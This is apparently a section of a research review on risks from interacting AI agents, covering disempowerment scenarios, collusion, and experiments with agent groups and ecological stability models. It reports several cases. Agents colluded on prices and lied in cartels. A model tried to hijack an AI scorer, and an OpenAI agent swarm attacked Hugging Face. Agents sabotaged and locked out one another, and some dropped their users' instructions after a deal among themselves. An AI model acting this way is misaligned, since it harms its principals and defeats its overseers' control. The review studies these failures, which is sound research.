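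Critch answered that alignment comes in degrees. In his example, a board of directors at first meets its automated chief executive regularly to correct its course. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the chief executive to hold fewer of them. Every board does the same while wishing that the others would stop. The chief executive follows instructions at each step, yet the company drifts away from what its directors care about. The critics still considered a system that keeps the board content while drifting from what the board really wants to be a textbook case of misalignment.

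They also doubted that the pressure is strong enough. Keeping people alive and comfortable would cost a rich, automated economy very little, so companies that bore the cost would fall behind slowly. One critic compared an owner who reinvests 95% of income with a world that averages 99%, and estimated that the owner's share of the economy would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown ten-thousandfold. (If wealth grows in proportion to reinvestment, the loss is nearer a third.) That would leave a lot of time for taxes and treaties. Critch worried about the early years, when ruthless firms' advantage might be too small to alarm any government and rivals might copy them to keep up.

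Another critic pointed out that a few governments control most of the world's economic and military power. Honest AI advisers would warn those governments' leaders that everyone, including them, was about to die, and governments have regulated companies over far smaller threats.

The ten firms show the limits of this reply. Honest AI fixes ignorance, but these firms already know everything. Each agent can truthfully tell its firm that all ten are heading for 0 when they could have 7. The warning changes nothing, because each firm still has the same incentive and none can bind the others.

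Still, extinction would hit every decision-maker personally, and each large state can impose rules on its own firms, so only a few parties would have to reach a deal to prevent it. If AI systems were reliably faithful, the production web could end as Critch describes only if governments also failed to an extraordinary degree. Preventing that outcome therefore depends mostly on alignment. But for smaller losses with many victims, such as thinner safety margins across an industry, no single firm or minister has enough at stake to step in, and making the agents more faithful doesn't help.

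The two problems also make each other worse. Competition is the main reason a company would give real power to a system before knowing whether it was faithful, so a failure to coordinate can cause the alignment failure that the critics found in the story.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) extends the worry from markets to culture and the state. It starts by observing that these large systems serve people tolerably well at present, for two reasons. People deliberately steer them by voting and choosing what to buy, and the systems need people to run. Firms need workers, who can leave, and states need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, who can refuse to cooperate.

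If AI does the work, people lose the influence they had as workers, which also weakens their influence as consumers and voters. Consumers without wages have little to spend, and a government that doesn't need its citizens has less reason to respond to their votes. Where institutions already reward things that are bad for people, AI will pursue those rewards more efficiently than human staff did. Losses of economic and political influence then reinforce each other. Companies that no longer depend on workers can use their wealth to obtain laws that favor automated production, and those laws speed up automation.

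Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. Relative disempowerment means people control a shrinking share of resources and decisions, though they may be richer than ever. Absolute disempowerment means they can no longer get what they need, which might happen if automated businesses outbid them for land and energy.

AI agents that faithfully do what their principals ask may not prevent a bad outcome. A company's agent is doing what it was asked when it helps cut the wage bill, and so is a ministry's agent when it helps the ministry manage with fewer officials. A bad outcome may not even require autonomous agents. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, suggests that workers will compete with human-AI teams before they compete with AI alone. If those teams win because they are faster, but their work reflects human values less well than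 the work of people on their own, a lot of important work could drift away from those values even though every team still includes a person.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) objects that all the feedback in the scenario makes matters worse, and society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. But people have usually responded to disruptive technology by interpreting what is happening to them, forming movements and counter-movements, and changing the law. Different countries also adopt a technology at different speeds. People act on expectations too. A rumour that a bank is failing can bring down a sound bank, and the expectation of powerful AI could likewise cause upheaval before the technology arrives.

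This criticism is convincing against the scenario as a forecast, but weaker against the mechanism. Opposition movements have relied on strikes, votes, taxes and boycotts, all of which Kulveit and colleagues expect to become less effective. If both sides are right, timing matters a great deal, because resistance is much more likely to succeed while employers and governments still need people.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that dependence on AI does not necessarily lead to disempowerment, and that disempowerment is permanent only if people have no realistic way to regain their influence. It is plausible that people would lose influence in a heavily automated economy, but harder to establish that they could never regain it.

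Arbel and colleagues propose companies that AI systems would run for human owners, and they address the possible objection that such companies would hasten the decline. They reply that the income from automation has to go somewhere whatever the law says, and that many kinds of disempowerment have political remedies. This seems right about income, since a state can tax an automated firm and pay its citizens. But it assumes that the state still answers to those citizens, which is in doubt.

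*The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that a single agent with a correctly specified aim of promoting human welfare could bring about the same end state, even with no competitors. People's power to overrule the agent interferes with whatever it is doing, and an objective that counts only welfare penalizes it very little for eroding that power. If so, having a single dominant AI system would not remove the danger, and gradual disempowerment is only partly a failure of interaction between systems.

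### Unruly swarms

Bariach and Law (2026) open *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, their case for looking beyond single models, with a parable about 100 fishing boats. After a radio message warns of whales, 90 boats turn back with empty holds. The other ten carry on and return with a full catch. Bariach and Law ask how many boats will turn back next time.

They define unruly swarms as populations of agents whose interactions produce behaviour that can't be made predictable by aligning each agent individually. They give two reasons to expect such swarms. First, a group can be misaligned even if every agent in it is aligned. Second, no real environment will contain only aligned agents, since some will have different values, some will have gone rogue, and some people will deliberately build agents without values. They want society to invest as seriously in the conditions under which agents interact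 as in the agents themselves.

The parable supports the second reason better than the first. The harm comes from ten boats that ignored a warning, and if all hundred had been well-behaved there would have been no harm. What it adds to the ten-firm game is time and a mixed population. Good conduct costs something, the others can see that it costs something, and so it may become rarer. (Whether AI populations would really evolve this way is a question about selection, and it has conditions of its own.)

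Bariach and Law also compare the situation to the state of nature in Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan* (1651), in which people live in constant strife because no common power keeps them in check. They write that agents lack the norms, reputations and laws that give people a reason for restraint. That overstates things a little, since most agents have owners who are subject to laws and can lose money or customers when an agent misbehaves. The comparison fits best where nobody can trace an agent to its owner, or where the owners answer to different authorities. Hobbes's solution was a single sovereign, but Baronchelli (2026), in *Who governs the swarm?*, thinks AI agents are more likely to end up with several. A few platforms would each govern their own agents tightly, and no one would be able to settle disputes between platforms.

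Anyone can predict what the ten firms' agents will do from one agent's goal and the list of payoffs, although *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) also states that safety tests of single agents cannot predict what happens when agents interact. A test of one agent alone leaves out the payoffs, but those are often available. A regulator could learn a good deal from knowing what each agent gains and loses when the others act, even without running a simulation.

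### What alignment would and wouldn't prevent

One way to sort these failures is to imagine replacing every agent with one perfectly faithful to its principal, while keeping everything else the same.

Some harms don't show up when a model is tested without other AIs. In one experiment, Hammond and colleagues trained a small Llama 2 model on 120 invented documents that mentioned tricks for manipulating language models, then had it write film reviews for a high score. The model tried to hijack the scorer in 4% of cases when the scorer appeared to be another AI, but never when it appeared to be a person. Testers have to include another AI to find this fault, but the fault is in one model, and its developer could train it out.

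A much larger incident may belong in the same group. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents in an evaluation attacked systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Some observers described the incident as the beginnings of a machine society, and others as a case of poor isolation and exposed passwords. A forum comment, *no amount of cooperation philosophy is going to save us*, gives a simpler explanation, that every agent in the swarm cared more about reaching its goal than about avoiding damage or obeying the law, and that no group dynamic was responsible. If that is correct, aligning the single model better would have prevented the attack. However, the commenter says only that they don't know of any group dynamic, and the agents left more than 70,000 messages and files, too many for investigators to read unaided.

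Other harms remain even when the agents are replaced with faithful ones. The ten firms still skip their checks and the petrol stations still keep their margins, because their agents were already faithful. The two drivers still block the ambulance until someone gives them a common rule. The divided cyberattack also still happens, since each model receives one harmless request and carries it out for a principal who happens to be malicious. Serving that principal more faithfully makes the harm worse, and a model with good values of its own could refuse only if it could see the whole plan.

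In Critch's "flash war" scenario, two countries each build an AI system to watch the other's weapons and set it to answer any attack with total destruction. One system malfunctions and falsely reports an attack, and the resulting war kills everyone. In a second version, people control the response under public orders to retaliate, and the outcome is the same. The systems and the people are obedient in both versions. More reliable detectors would make the war less likely, but a single error is fatal because the two governments chose to deter each other with threats they had arranged to carry out at once.

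## What have experiments with groups of AI agents shown?

Since 2024, researchers have put language-model agents into games, simulated markets and shared software projects to see how they behave together. Most groups have fewer than a hundred agents, and most consist of copies of one model. Several of the best-known results come from models that their developers have since replaced, so a finding from 2024 or 2025 needs checking on newer models before anyone bases a rule on it.

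### Conventions that nobody chose

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, asked whether a group of agents could settle on a convention without anyone choosing it for them. Their study, which *Science Advances* published in 2025, uses a naming game. A program repeatedly picks two agents at random from a group of 24, and each names a letter from a list of ten. Both gain 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent sees a record of its last five rounds, but its prompt never mentions a wider group, so its only incentive is to match its current partner.

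One letter still became dominant with all four models in the study (Llama 2, Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet). Groups of 200 agents converged about as quickly as groups of 24.

Some letters won far more often than others. Sometimes the model favoured a letter from the start. When agents could choose from the whole alphabet, nearly all of them opened with A. But a group could also develop a favourite when its members had none. When the only choices were Q and M, Llama 3.1 opened with M 50.8% of the time over 10,000 trials, which is statistically indistinguishable from a coin toss. By the third round it chose M 56.3% of the time. This shift came from how the model reacted to failure. An agent that had played M against Q, then switched to Q and met M, went back to M 85% of the time. An agent that had played Q against M, then switched to M and met Q, went back to Q only 45% of the time.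 So M won a few more matches, agents met it more often, and the group moved towards it.

Flint Ashery and colleagues conclude that developers must test alignment in groups, because isolated agents give little sign of such a bias. Their own results, however, indicate that the lopsided reaction is present in an individual model, so a tester could find it by giving a single agent the two mirror-image histories. Testing an agent with an empty memory would miss it. The main obstacle to testing single agents is the number of possible histories. With two letters, each round has four possible outcomes, so five remembered rounds give 4⁵ = 1,024 histories. With ten letters, each round has 100 possible outcomes, so five rounds give 100⁵, or ten billion. Running the whole group is a practical way to find out which histories occur.

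The researchers also planted agents that always played the rival letter, to see how many it took to overturn an established convention. It took between 2% and 67% of the group, depending on the model and the letter. Experiments with people suggest a threshold of about 25%. The 2% figure represents one agent among 48 copies of Llama 3, though those agents remembered only three rounds, which probably made them easier to sway. Llama 3.1 groups abandoned their weaker letter without any planted agents. This evidence does not support writing a general tipping point for AI populations into a rule.

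Barrie and Törnberg suspected that the models had seen such games in their training data. When they showed a model the prompt, it identified a coordination game and recommended repeating whatever had worked. In their *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery and colleagues point out that the models treated the game as one with a single partner. If every agent had stuck to its first success, different pairs would have settled on different letters and the group would never have agreed. Recalling game theory also doesn't explain why a planted minority could overturn a settled convention. The reply seems to answer the critics well. A bigger weakness of the experiment is that an agent loses nothing by giving up a letter of the alphabet. It might resist changing a convention much more if its owner cared about it.

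### High prices without instructions

The German petrol stations' algorithms apparently learned to avoid price wars. Fish and colleagues tested whether language models would do the same without being told to. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) reports that they claimed to be the first to test this by experiment. Their agents kept prices above the competitive level, and *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports that the result held when the prompt's wording changed.

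In those experiments, a seller that charged more than its rival still kept some customers. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) also tested a market in which two sellers offer an identical product and the cheaper one gets every customer. Each seller can gain by slightly undercutting the other until the price is close to cost. Most conventional pricing algorithms eventually reach that price, though some need millions of rounds.

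Whether language models kept prices high depended on how the experimenters set them up. Two agents could keep prices high when each saw the full record of past prices, including its rival's, and chose a new price every round. Two agents pushed prices down towards cost when each received a summary of past results and, every 25 rounds, gave a set of probabilities from which a program drew the prices.

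Bichler and colleagues think the full record makes a high price easy for both agents to recognise and keep to. An agent working from summaries mostly learns that a high price failed to sell, so it shifts towards lower ones. The researchers also paired an agent that posted prices from the full record with one that couldn't see its rival's prices. The first could set a high price for the second to undercut slightly, and both prices could stay above cost. An auditor who read the prompts and tested the model would miss these effects, because they depend on what data the agent receives and how often it acts.

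Differences between the sellers matter too. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* finds that high prices are harder to sustain when one agent is less patient than the other. A textbook example shows why. Suppose two sellers each earn 5 per round while prices stay high. A seller that undercuts earns 10 once, and the price war that follows leaves it with nothing. If δ is the value today of one unit of profit in the next round, keeping the price high is worth

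5 + 5δ + 5δ² + … = 5 / (1 − δ)

This is at least 10 only if δ is at least ½. A seller with a δ of 0.4 will undercut, however patient its rival is. Two copies of one model with the same instructions will tend to be equally patient, so experiments with copies probably overstate how easily rival firms' agents would keep prices up.

Newer models still coordinate on prices. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a pricing game with three to eight Claude agents, each instructed to maximise its own profit. When the agents could message one another privately, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round, and when they couldn't, they used the public listings to match one another's prices to the penny.

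Changing how a model is trained may affect its behaviour more than switching to a different model. In Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation in which AI-run vending businesses compete, some Claude models lied and formed cartels. Anthropic traced this to training for business tasks and for resisting hostile agents. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, reports that the behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left that training out of Claude Opus 4.8. So a developer can affect how a market of agents behaves, for better or worse, without changing the market itself. It's less clear that a developer could remove the price-matching, which requires neither lying nor agreement.

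All of these results come from simulations. Firms began using language models for pricing only recently, so researchers have little public data on what happens in real shops.

### Marketplaces with agents on both sides

Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, built a simulated market at Microsoft to see how well agents shop for people when the sellers are agents too. In the larger version, 100 agents bought for customers and 300 sold for businesses, such as Mexican restaurants. A customer might want a plate of crispy flautas from somewhere with outdoor seating and live music. The researchers added up each customer's gain,

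U = V × F − P

where V is the value of the order to the customer, P is the price, and F is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 if it doesn't. They set V at twice the average price of the dishes. If flautas cost $11 on average, a customer who gets them for $10 at the right sort of place is $12 better off. A customer who pays $10 at a restaurant without live music is $10 worse off.

Shopping agents using GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible total when the market gave each agent the three best-matching businesses. They did worse with a keyword search, but still better than a shopper who knew only menus and prices and chose the cheapest match.

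When a search returned 100 businesses instead of three, customers' total gain fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. All the models also strongly favoured the first offer to arrive, which gave sellers 10 to 30 times as much advantage from speed as from quality. Bansal and colleagues suspect the two results are connected, because an agent that contacts more unsuitable businesses is more likely to receive an unsuitable offer first.

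GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning in the test of longer lists, so its drop may overstate the problem in ordinary use. The market also had no reviews or ratings, and these might help a slow but excellent restaurant. The bias towards first offers is still a clear case where the rules of a market matter more than the choice of model. A marketplace could hold all offers for a minute and release them together, so that sellers would gain very little by responding quickly.

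In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents traded employees' real belongings. In December 2025, 69 employees told Claude what they would like to buy and sell, and each employee's agent had $100 to spend. The agents haggled without consulting the employees, and one employee ended up with a snowboard identical to one he already owned. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees then met to swap the goods.

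Anthropic also ran three parallel versions of the market without carrying out the deals. In two of these, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's best model, or Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. On average, an Opus agent sold the same item for $2.68 more than a Haiku agent did and bought it for $2.45 less. The median price was $12. An Opus agent sold one broken folding bike for $65, and a Haiku agent sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. Instructions to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect.

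The people with the weaker agent didn't notice their disadvantage. Participants rated the fairness of deals on a seven-point scale, with 4 meaning fair, and gave deals by Opus agents an average of 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. The participants were volunteers from one company trading with colleagues, so ordinary customers might be more suspicious. But someone who sees only the final price has little to compare it with. A regulator who waited for complaints could therefore miss a large and steady transfer of money from people with cheap agents to people with expensive ones.

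### Agents that share a job

In a market, the agents' interests differ. Agents inside one company usually have a common goal, and their failures look more like those of a badly run office. *More Robust Multi-Agent Systems* describes how Mert Cemri and colleagues catalogued them in 2025. They ran multi-agent frameworks, including AG2 and ChatDev, on programming and mathematics problems with GPT-4o as the model, and collected the full record of more than 150 failed attempts. Annotators sorted the failures into 14 types under three headings:

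- poor specification, as when an agent loses track of its role
- poor coordination, as when an agent withholds information or doesn't ask for clarification
- poor checking, as when a team stops without making sure that it has finished

Better prompts raised AG2's accuracy on the mathematics problems from 84.3% to 89%, and a new division of roles raised it to 88.8%. ChatDev improved by less than two points with either change. Since Cemri and colleagues looked only at failures, a company can't use their catalogue to estimate how often each type will occur. In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) give a shorter list of six failure types, which also covers faults that similar models share and conflicting goals among agents from different departments.

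Some of the office failures are already less common in newer models. Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 agents build a text-based fantasy game in 12 hours and tracked how many of their proposed code changes were merged into the shared project. The 80-agent groups running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 each proposed around 900 changes and abandoned most of them, often because the changes conflicted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents got most of their changes merged, but largely because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents managed to work on shared files and still finish. Telling the agents which teams to form, or appointing one as chief executive, made little difference, and all the groups produced bad games.

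Identical agents can also get in one another's way because they have the same idea at the same time. Anthropic gave a group of agents a system with limited capacity for running jobs and no other way to coordinate. The agents kept asking for a turn, up to 30 times a second. Each agent's persistence would have been harmless on its own, but in one run the group sent 2.4 million requests and got 117 jobs accepted.

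The gap between models is wider in group decisions. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a decision to make, such as whom to hire. The facts that all four had pointed to the wrong choice, but each agent also had information the others lacked, which together pointed to the right one. Groups running on Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time. Groups running on other models did so between 17% and 36% of the time, although a single agent with all the facts was almost always right. Human committees have the same weakness because they tend to discuss what everyone already knows.

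In a related test, an agent had to rely on four sources, one of which sometimes lied. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 stayed near 85% accuracy while the Sonnet models fell to 62%. The lies came from a script that never adapted, so a determined human fraudster might deceive Mythos 5 more often.

Anthropic also tested how agents behave when they unknowingly receive incompatible orders. It told three copies of a model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, and didn't tell them about one another. With every model, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage one another's work. With Mythos 5, 98% of the 120 runs ended in a truce, but with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs either ended with one agent shutting the others out or never settled.

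A truce between agents can go against what their owners would want. Mythos agents often locked the others out first and agreed to a truce later. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents held a contest to see which version of the program ran fastest, and the losers gave up their assignments. This settled the matter civilly, but the losing agents dropped their users' instructions because of a deal among themselves, without asking any person.

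### Talking without instructions

Developers usually decide which agents can talk to one another. In *Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)*, Eichhorn, Schirmer and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents would communicate without being asked. They ran each of 13 current models in groups of five copies. Each agent had to predict the outputs of eight hidden mathematical functions and could look up only a few values of each function. Its score depended only on its own predictions. The prompt mentioned a message board but not who else might be using it.

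Among OpenAI's models, the stronger ones posted more messages. GPT-6 Luna posted none, GPT-5.6 Terra about 7 per run, GPT-6.1 Sol 28 and GPT-6 Astra 35. The link between model strength and posting was weaker across all 13 models. Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus posted nothing, and Claude Fable 5.1 posted about 5 messages, mostly reports of finished work.

Only three models gained much from the board. Astra and Sol improved by about 0.1 on a scale where always guessing zero scores 0.5 and a perfect performance scores 1. Google's Gemini 4 Argon rose from 0.63 to 0.94 and overtook both. In a sample run, the Argon agents asked one another not to use up their lookups yet and then divided the work, while the Astra agents shared their findings after using most of theirs.

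Agents talked most when they had something to gain. After reading a colleague's message, Sol agents posted about 32 further messages per run if all their functions were the same, and about 8 if none were. When Eichhorn and colleagues removed the board and left a note asking for data in a shared folder, Sol and Astra still replied in every run where lookups were scarce. When the folder was empty, no agent tried to make contact. So these models readily join an exchange someone else has started, but the experiment is weaker evidence that they will start one.

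The study followed the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI agents. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately found one another, and Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that they formed a hierarchy in which one agent assigned jobs. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that about 700 joined the attack, up from earlier estimates of one or two. OpenAI believes that training models to work under a coordinating agent made them more willing to defer to other agents. Anderson adds that agents probably came across the group only if they were already looking for ways to cheat, so it is hard to tell how much the group contributed to its members' misbehavior.

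### A social network for agents

Moltbook, which opened in January 2026, seemed to offer a chance to watch agents interact outside controlled experiments. It resembles the discussion site Reddit, but AI agents write the posts and comments, and people are only supposed to watch. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) reports over two million registered agents and assumes the site has no human users. Early visitors found agents discussing their own consciousness, founding a religion called Crustafarianism and publishing manifestos against humanity. Meta bought the site in March.

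People heavily influenced the most famous material on Moltbook. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) uses the timing of posts to separate agents that ran by themselves from those that people were prompting. An outage provided a check on this method, because owners had to log their agents back in afterwards and the two groups returned differently. The claims of consciousness, the religion, the manifestos and the cryptocurrency promotions came overwhelmingly from agents with strong signs of direct human prompting. *Form Without Function* (2026) cites a report by the security firm Wiz, which found millions of Moltbook's access keys exposed and called the site a network that "any human can control".

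It is harder to tell how much of the remaining activity people steered. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) concludes that public traces alone can't settle the question. The timing of posts is also an imperfect guide, since an owner can tell an agent once to preach a new religion and then leave it to post on a regular schedule.

*The Moltbook Illusion* finds that the agents that did seem to run by themselves returned one another's comments 23 times less often than people do on human social networks. One analysis reviewed in *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) found that a tenth of the posts collected almost 97% of the upvotes. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) suggests that either Moltbook is mostly a thin imitation of human social media or agents have a social life that looks very different from ours.

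Eichhorn and colleagues' findings fit the first reading better. Their agents continued a conversation when it helped with their own task and mostly stopped when it didn't. An agent on Moltbook usually gains nothing by replying. On that reading, the quiet on Moltbook is weak evidence of what agents would do if they shared a problem, and a busier network of agents with common work could behave quite differently.

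### What holds up across models

The table compares the main effects. "Outside a simulation" means that someone observed the effect among agents doing real work or trading real goods.

| Effect | Which models | What changes it | Outside a simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A group settles on one convention | All four older models in the naming game | A committed minority can replace the convention | Not shown |
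| Sellers keep prices high | Models old and new | What price data the agents see, how patient they are, perhaps training | Older pricing algorithms only |
| Buyers favour the first offer | Every model in Magentic Marketplace | Untested in the newest models | Not shown |
| The stronger agent gets the better price | Opus 4.5 against Haiku 4.5 | Aggressive instructions made no clear difference | Partly, since the goods were real but the comparison used simulated deals |
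| Groups overlook what one member knows | Severe in all the models except Mythos 5 | A stronger model | Not shown |
| Agents with clashing orders sabotage one another | Every Claude model in the test | Newer models usually reach a truce | Anthropic saw similar behaviour in real use |
| Agents message one another unasked | Some models from all five developers | Shared tasks increase it | Yes, at OpenAI in July 2026 |

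Hammond and colleagues predicted that coordination failures would fade as agents improved, while conflict and collusion might get worse. The experiments support the prediction about coordination fairly well. The newest models merge their work, catch liars and use other agents' knowledge much more often than models from a few months earlier. Agents have also kept prices high, as predicted, because high prices are profitable. The results on conflict are mixed, since the most capable models were quick to use force but also the most likely to make peace.

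*Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) used predictions written down in advance to test whether a small change in rewards produces a small change in behaviour, as people who model large populations often assume. At three levels of capability, none of the populations responded smoothly. Some moved all the way at once, and others didn't move at all. A regulator who tried to adjust a rule gradually might therefore see no effect at first, tighten it again and get an abrupt change.

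Almost all the evidence comes from small groups of identical agents. Anthropic's largest swarm had 80 members, compared with 10,000 in OpenAI's mathematics run, and Eichhorn and colleagues never mixed models from different developers, although any real market would include such a mix. Real incidents involve more agents, but investigators hear about the fleets that misbehaved. The July attack shows that agents can organise themselves at that scale, but we can't estimate how often they will without counting the fleets that had the same opportunity and didn't take it.

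## What do ecological and systems models say about the stability of AI populations?

Experiments with at most a few hundred agents can't show what happens as a population grows much larger. Ecologists have debated a similar problem since the 1950s, asking whether a community with many species and many links between them is more or less stable. They call a community stable if it returns to its usual state after a small disturbance, such as a bad winter for one species.

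Many early ecologists expected complexity to make ecosystems more stable. Robert MacArthur observed in 1955 that food webs with more alternative routes for energy were more stable. Simulations by Gardner and Ashby in 1970 cast doubt on this, and in 1972 Robert May gave a general argument that large, randomly connected communities are unstable. In *Will a Large Complex System be Stable?*, Thorne (2026) recounts this history and notes that decades of criticism have not settled the debate.

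### May's criterion

Start with S species at an equilibrium, a set of population sizes at which none is growing or shrinking. Disturb them slightly, and let zᵢ be the distance of species i from its equilibrium size. As long as the disturbance is small, zᵢ changes at approximately this rate:

dzᵢ/dt = −d·zᵢ + Σⱼ aᵢⱼzⱼ

The first term is self-regulation. A species with too many members runs short of food or nesting sites, so on its own it would return to normal at rate d. The second term adds up the influence of all the other species, where aᵢⱼ is the effect of species j on species i.

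Nobody knows all the values of aᵢⱼ in a large community, so May drew them at random. Each is nonzero with probability C, which ecologists call the connectance. Helpful and harmful effects balance on average, and their standard deviation, σ, measures their typical strength.

Each species is then subject to about SC others. If all their effects pointed the same way, the combined push would be about σSC. With random signs most of it cancels, leaving about σ√(SC), just as 100 coin tosses usually leave heads and tails about 10 apart. The community is stable if self-regulation is stronger than this push:

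σ√(SC) < d

*Stability of Ecological Systems* (Chen, Wang and Liu, 2023) explains the mathematics behind this intuition. The table of effects has S eigenvalues, and the real part of each is the rate at which one pattern of disturbance grows or shrinks. In a large random table, the eigenvalues fill a disc of radius σ√(SC). Self-regulation moves the disc left by d, and every pattern shrinks only if the whole disc lies left of zero.

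If σ = 0.3, C = 0.2 and d = 1, a community of 50 species is stable, because SC is 10 and 0.3 × √10 = 0.95, which is below d. With 60 species, SC is 12 and 0.3 × √12 = 1.04, which is above d, so some small disturbance will grow. The limit is d²/(σ²C), or about 55 species. Each of the 60 species would be well regulated on its own, so the instability is an interaction failure in the sense used for AI agents.

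In May's criterion, the number of species matters only through its effect on SC, the number of links per species, which rose from 10 to 12. If 10,000 species had only ten links each, the push would still be 0.95. By this criterion, a population can keep growing without becoming unstable as long as its members don't gain more links.

### What the symbols could mean for AI agents

To apply the criterion to AI, someone has to decide what z measures. It could be a price, a number of requests per second or the share of an agent's answers that are wrong. The criterion's other quantities are harder to specify.

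| Symbol | In a food web | Among AI agents | Can anyone measure it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | Number of species | Number of agents that react separately | Roughly, within one company's fleet |
| C | Share of possible links that exist | Share of agents that can affect one another through messages, files, prices or queues | From logs within a fleet, but not across owners |
| σ | Typical effect of one species on another | How much one agent changes its behaviour when another does | Only in experiments |
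| d | How quickly a species returns to normal by itself | Spending limits, rate limits, human review and the agent's own tendency to stop | Nobody has an agreed method |

Counting S raises the same problem that Arbel and colleagues had with counting AIs. If a thousand copies of a model react identically to the same signal, they behave like one large species, and May's assumption of independent effects fails. An experimenter could estimate σ by changing one agent's price by a cent and recording how much the others change theirs, but no one can do this across a real market of rival firms.

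Self-regulation is the least familiar of the four and may be the most useful. Anthropic's agents at the shared job queue kept sending requests no matter how often the system rejected them, so d, May's term for self-regulation, was close to zero. Doubling an agent's waiting time after each rejection would have added some self-regulation without requiring the agents to communicate.

The equation also assumes that a small disturbance has a proportionate effect. That is often reasonable for hares, but the populations of language models in *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics* either changed all at once or didn't change, so the equation could miss a sudden change.

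### Links that cancel and links that add up

May's assumption that interactions have random signs is the easiest to challenge. Suppose two agents each have d = 1. If each pushes the other in the same direction with a strength of 1.1, a disturbance grows at a rate of 0.1. If A pushes B up while B pushes A down with the same strength, the disturbance passes back and forth between them and dies away.

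Predators and prey form pairs of the second kind, since more hares mean more lynx and more lynx mean fewer hares. In *Stability criteria for complex ecosystems*, Allesina and Tang (2011) calculated that when every link joins a predator to its prey, σ√(SC) can reach about 2.75 times d before the community becomes unstable. When every pair of linked species either help each other or harm each other, the limit is only 0.61 times d. In the example above, the largest stable community rises from about 55 species to 420 with predator-prey links and falls to 20 with links of mutual help or harm.

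A supervising agent that slows a worker down when it does too much is like a predator, because more work brings more supervision, which then reduces the work. The two Amazon bots that drove up the price of a biology textbook instead reinforced each other, since each one's price increase prompted an increase by the other.

If all the effects in a community are helpful, nothing cancels. Allesina and Tang's condition is then

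σ(S − 1)C√(2/π) < d

Doubling the number of links per species now doubles the push, whereas with random signs the push would grow by a factor of only 1.4. AI agents that copy one another, or that all react to the same news in the same way, would be closer to this case than to May's.

Realistic structure does not always help. In one set of simulations, Allesina and Tang found that randomly linked communities had at least an even chance of stability with up to 26 species. The figure was 148 for predators and prey linked at random, but only 75 or 125 when the links followed two standard models of real food webs. The review by Chen and colleagues covers several other features:

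- An uneven spread of links makes random communities less stable. If ξ measures the unevenness, with 1 meaning an even spread, a ξ of 2 would cut the limit in the example from 55 species to about 28.
- Dividing a community into modules helps moderately, but only if the modules are of similar size and the effects are harmful on average.
- Delays in species' reactions usually make things worse.
- Real food webs are stable only when most of their species regulate themselves strongly.

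The first of these results is discouraging for a common design, a fleet in which every agent reports to one coordinator, because its links are spread very unevenly. But the coordinator is also well placed to act as the predator, and the formula for ξ assumes random signs, so it may not apply to such a fleet.

Thorne's method uses the actual table of effects and assumes no randomness. It separates the part of the table that cancels within each pair from the part that doesn't. If the leftover part is weaker than the self-regulation of the least regulated member, the system is stable. The test is cautious, because a system can fail it and still be stable. It suits a company that can measure how its own agents affect one another, and it draws attention to the least regulated agent, which an average value of d would hide.

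### The assumed equilibrium

May's calculation assumes a community already at equilibrium and does not explain how it got there. Poley, Baron and Galla (2022), in *Generalised Lotka-Volterra model with hierarchical interactions*, point out that a random table of effects may not correspond to any possible community, because the equilibrium might require some species to have a negative population.

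Lotka–Volterra models, named after two scientists of the 1920s, avoid this problem by following the populations themselves. In a simple version, the size xᵢ of each population changes according to

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(1 − xᵢ + Σⱼ αᵢⱼxⱼ)

A species on its own grows until its population xᵢ reaches 1. When many species have random effects αᵢⱼ on one another, some die out, and the survivors' populations may or may not stabilize.

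As interactions get stronger, a community starts losing species well before it becomes unstable. According to *Complex Systems in Ecology* (Akjouj, Barbier and colleagues, 2022), all N species in a large random community survive only if the combined push, as defined above, stays below about 1/√(2 ln N), a threshold that falls as N grows. For 50 species the threshold is roughly 0.36, so the community with a push of 0.95, which is stable by May's criterion, would probably have lost some species before reaching equilibrium.

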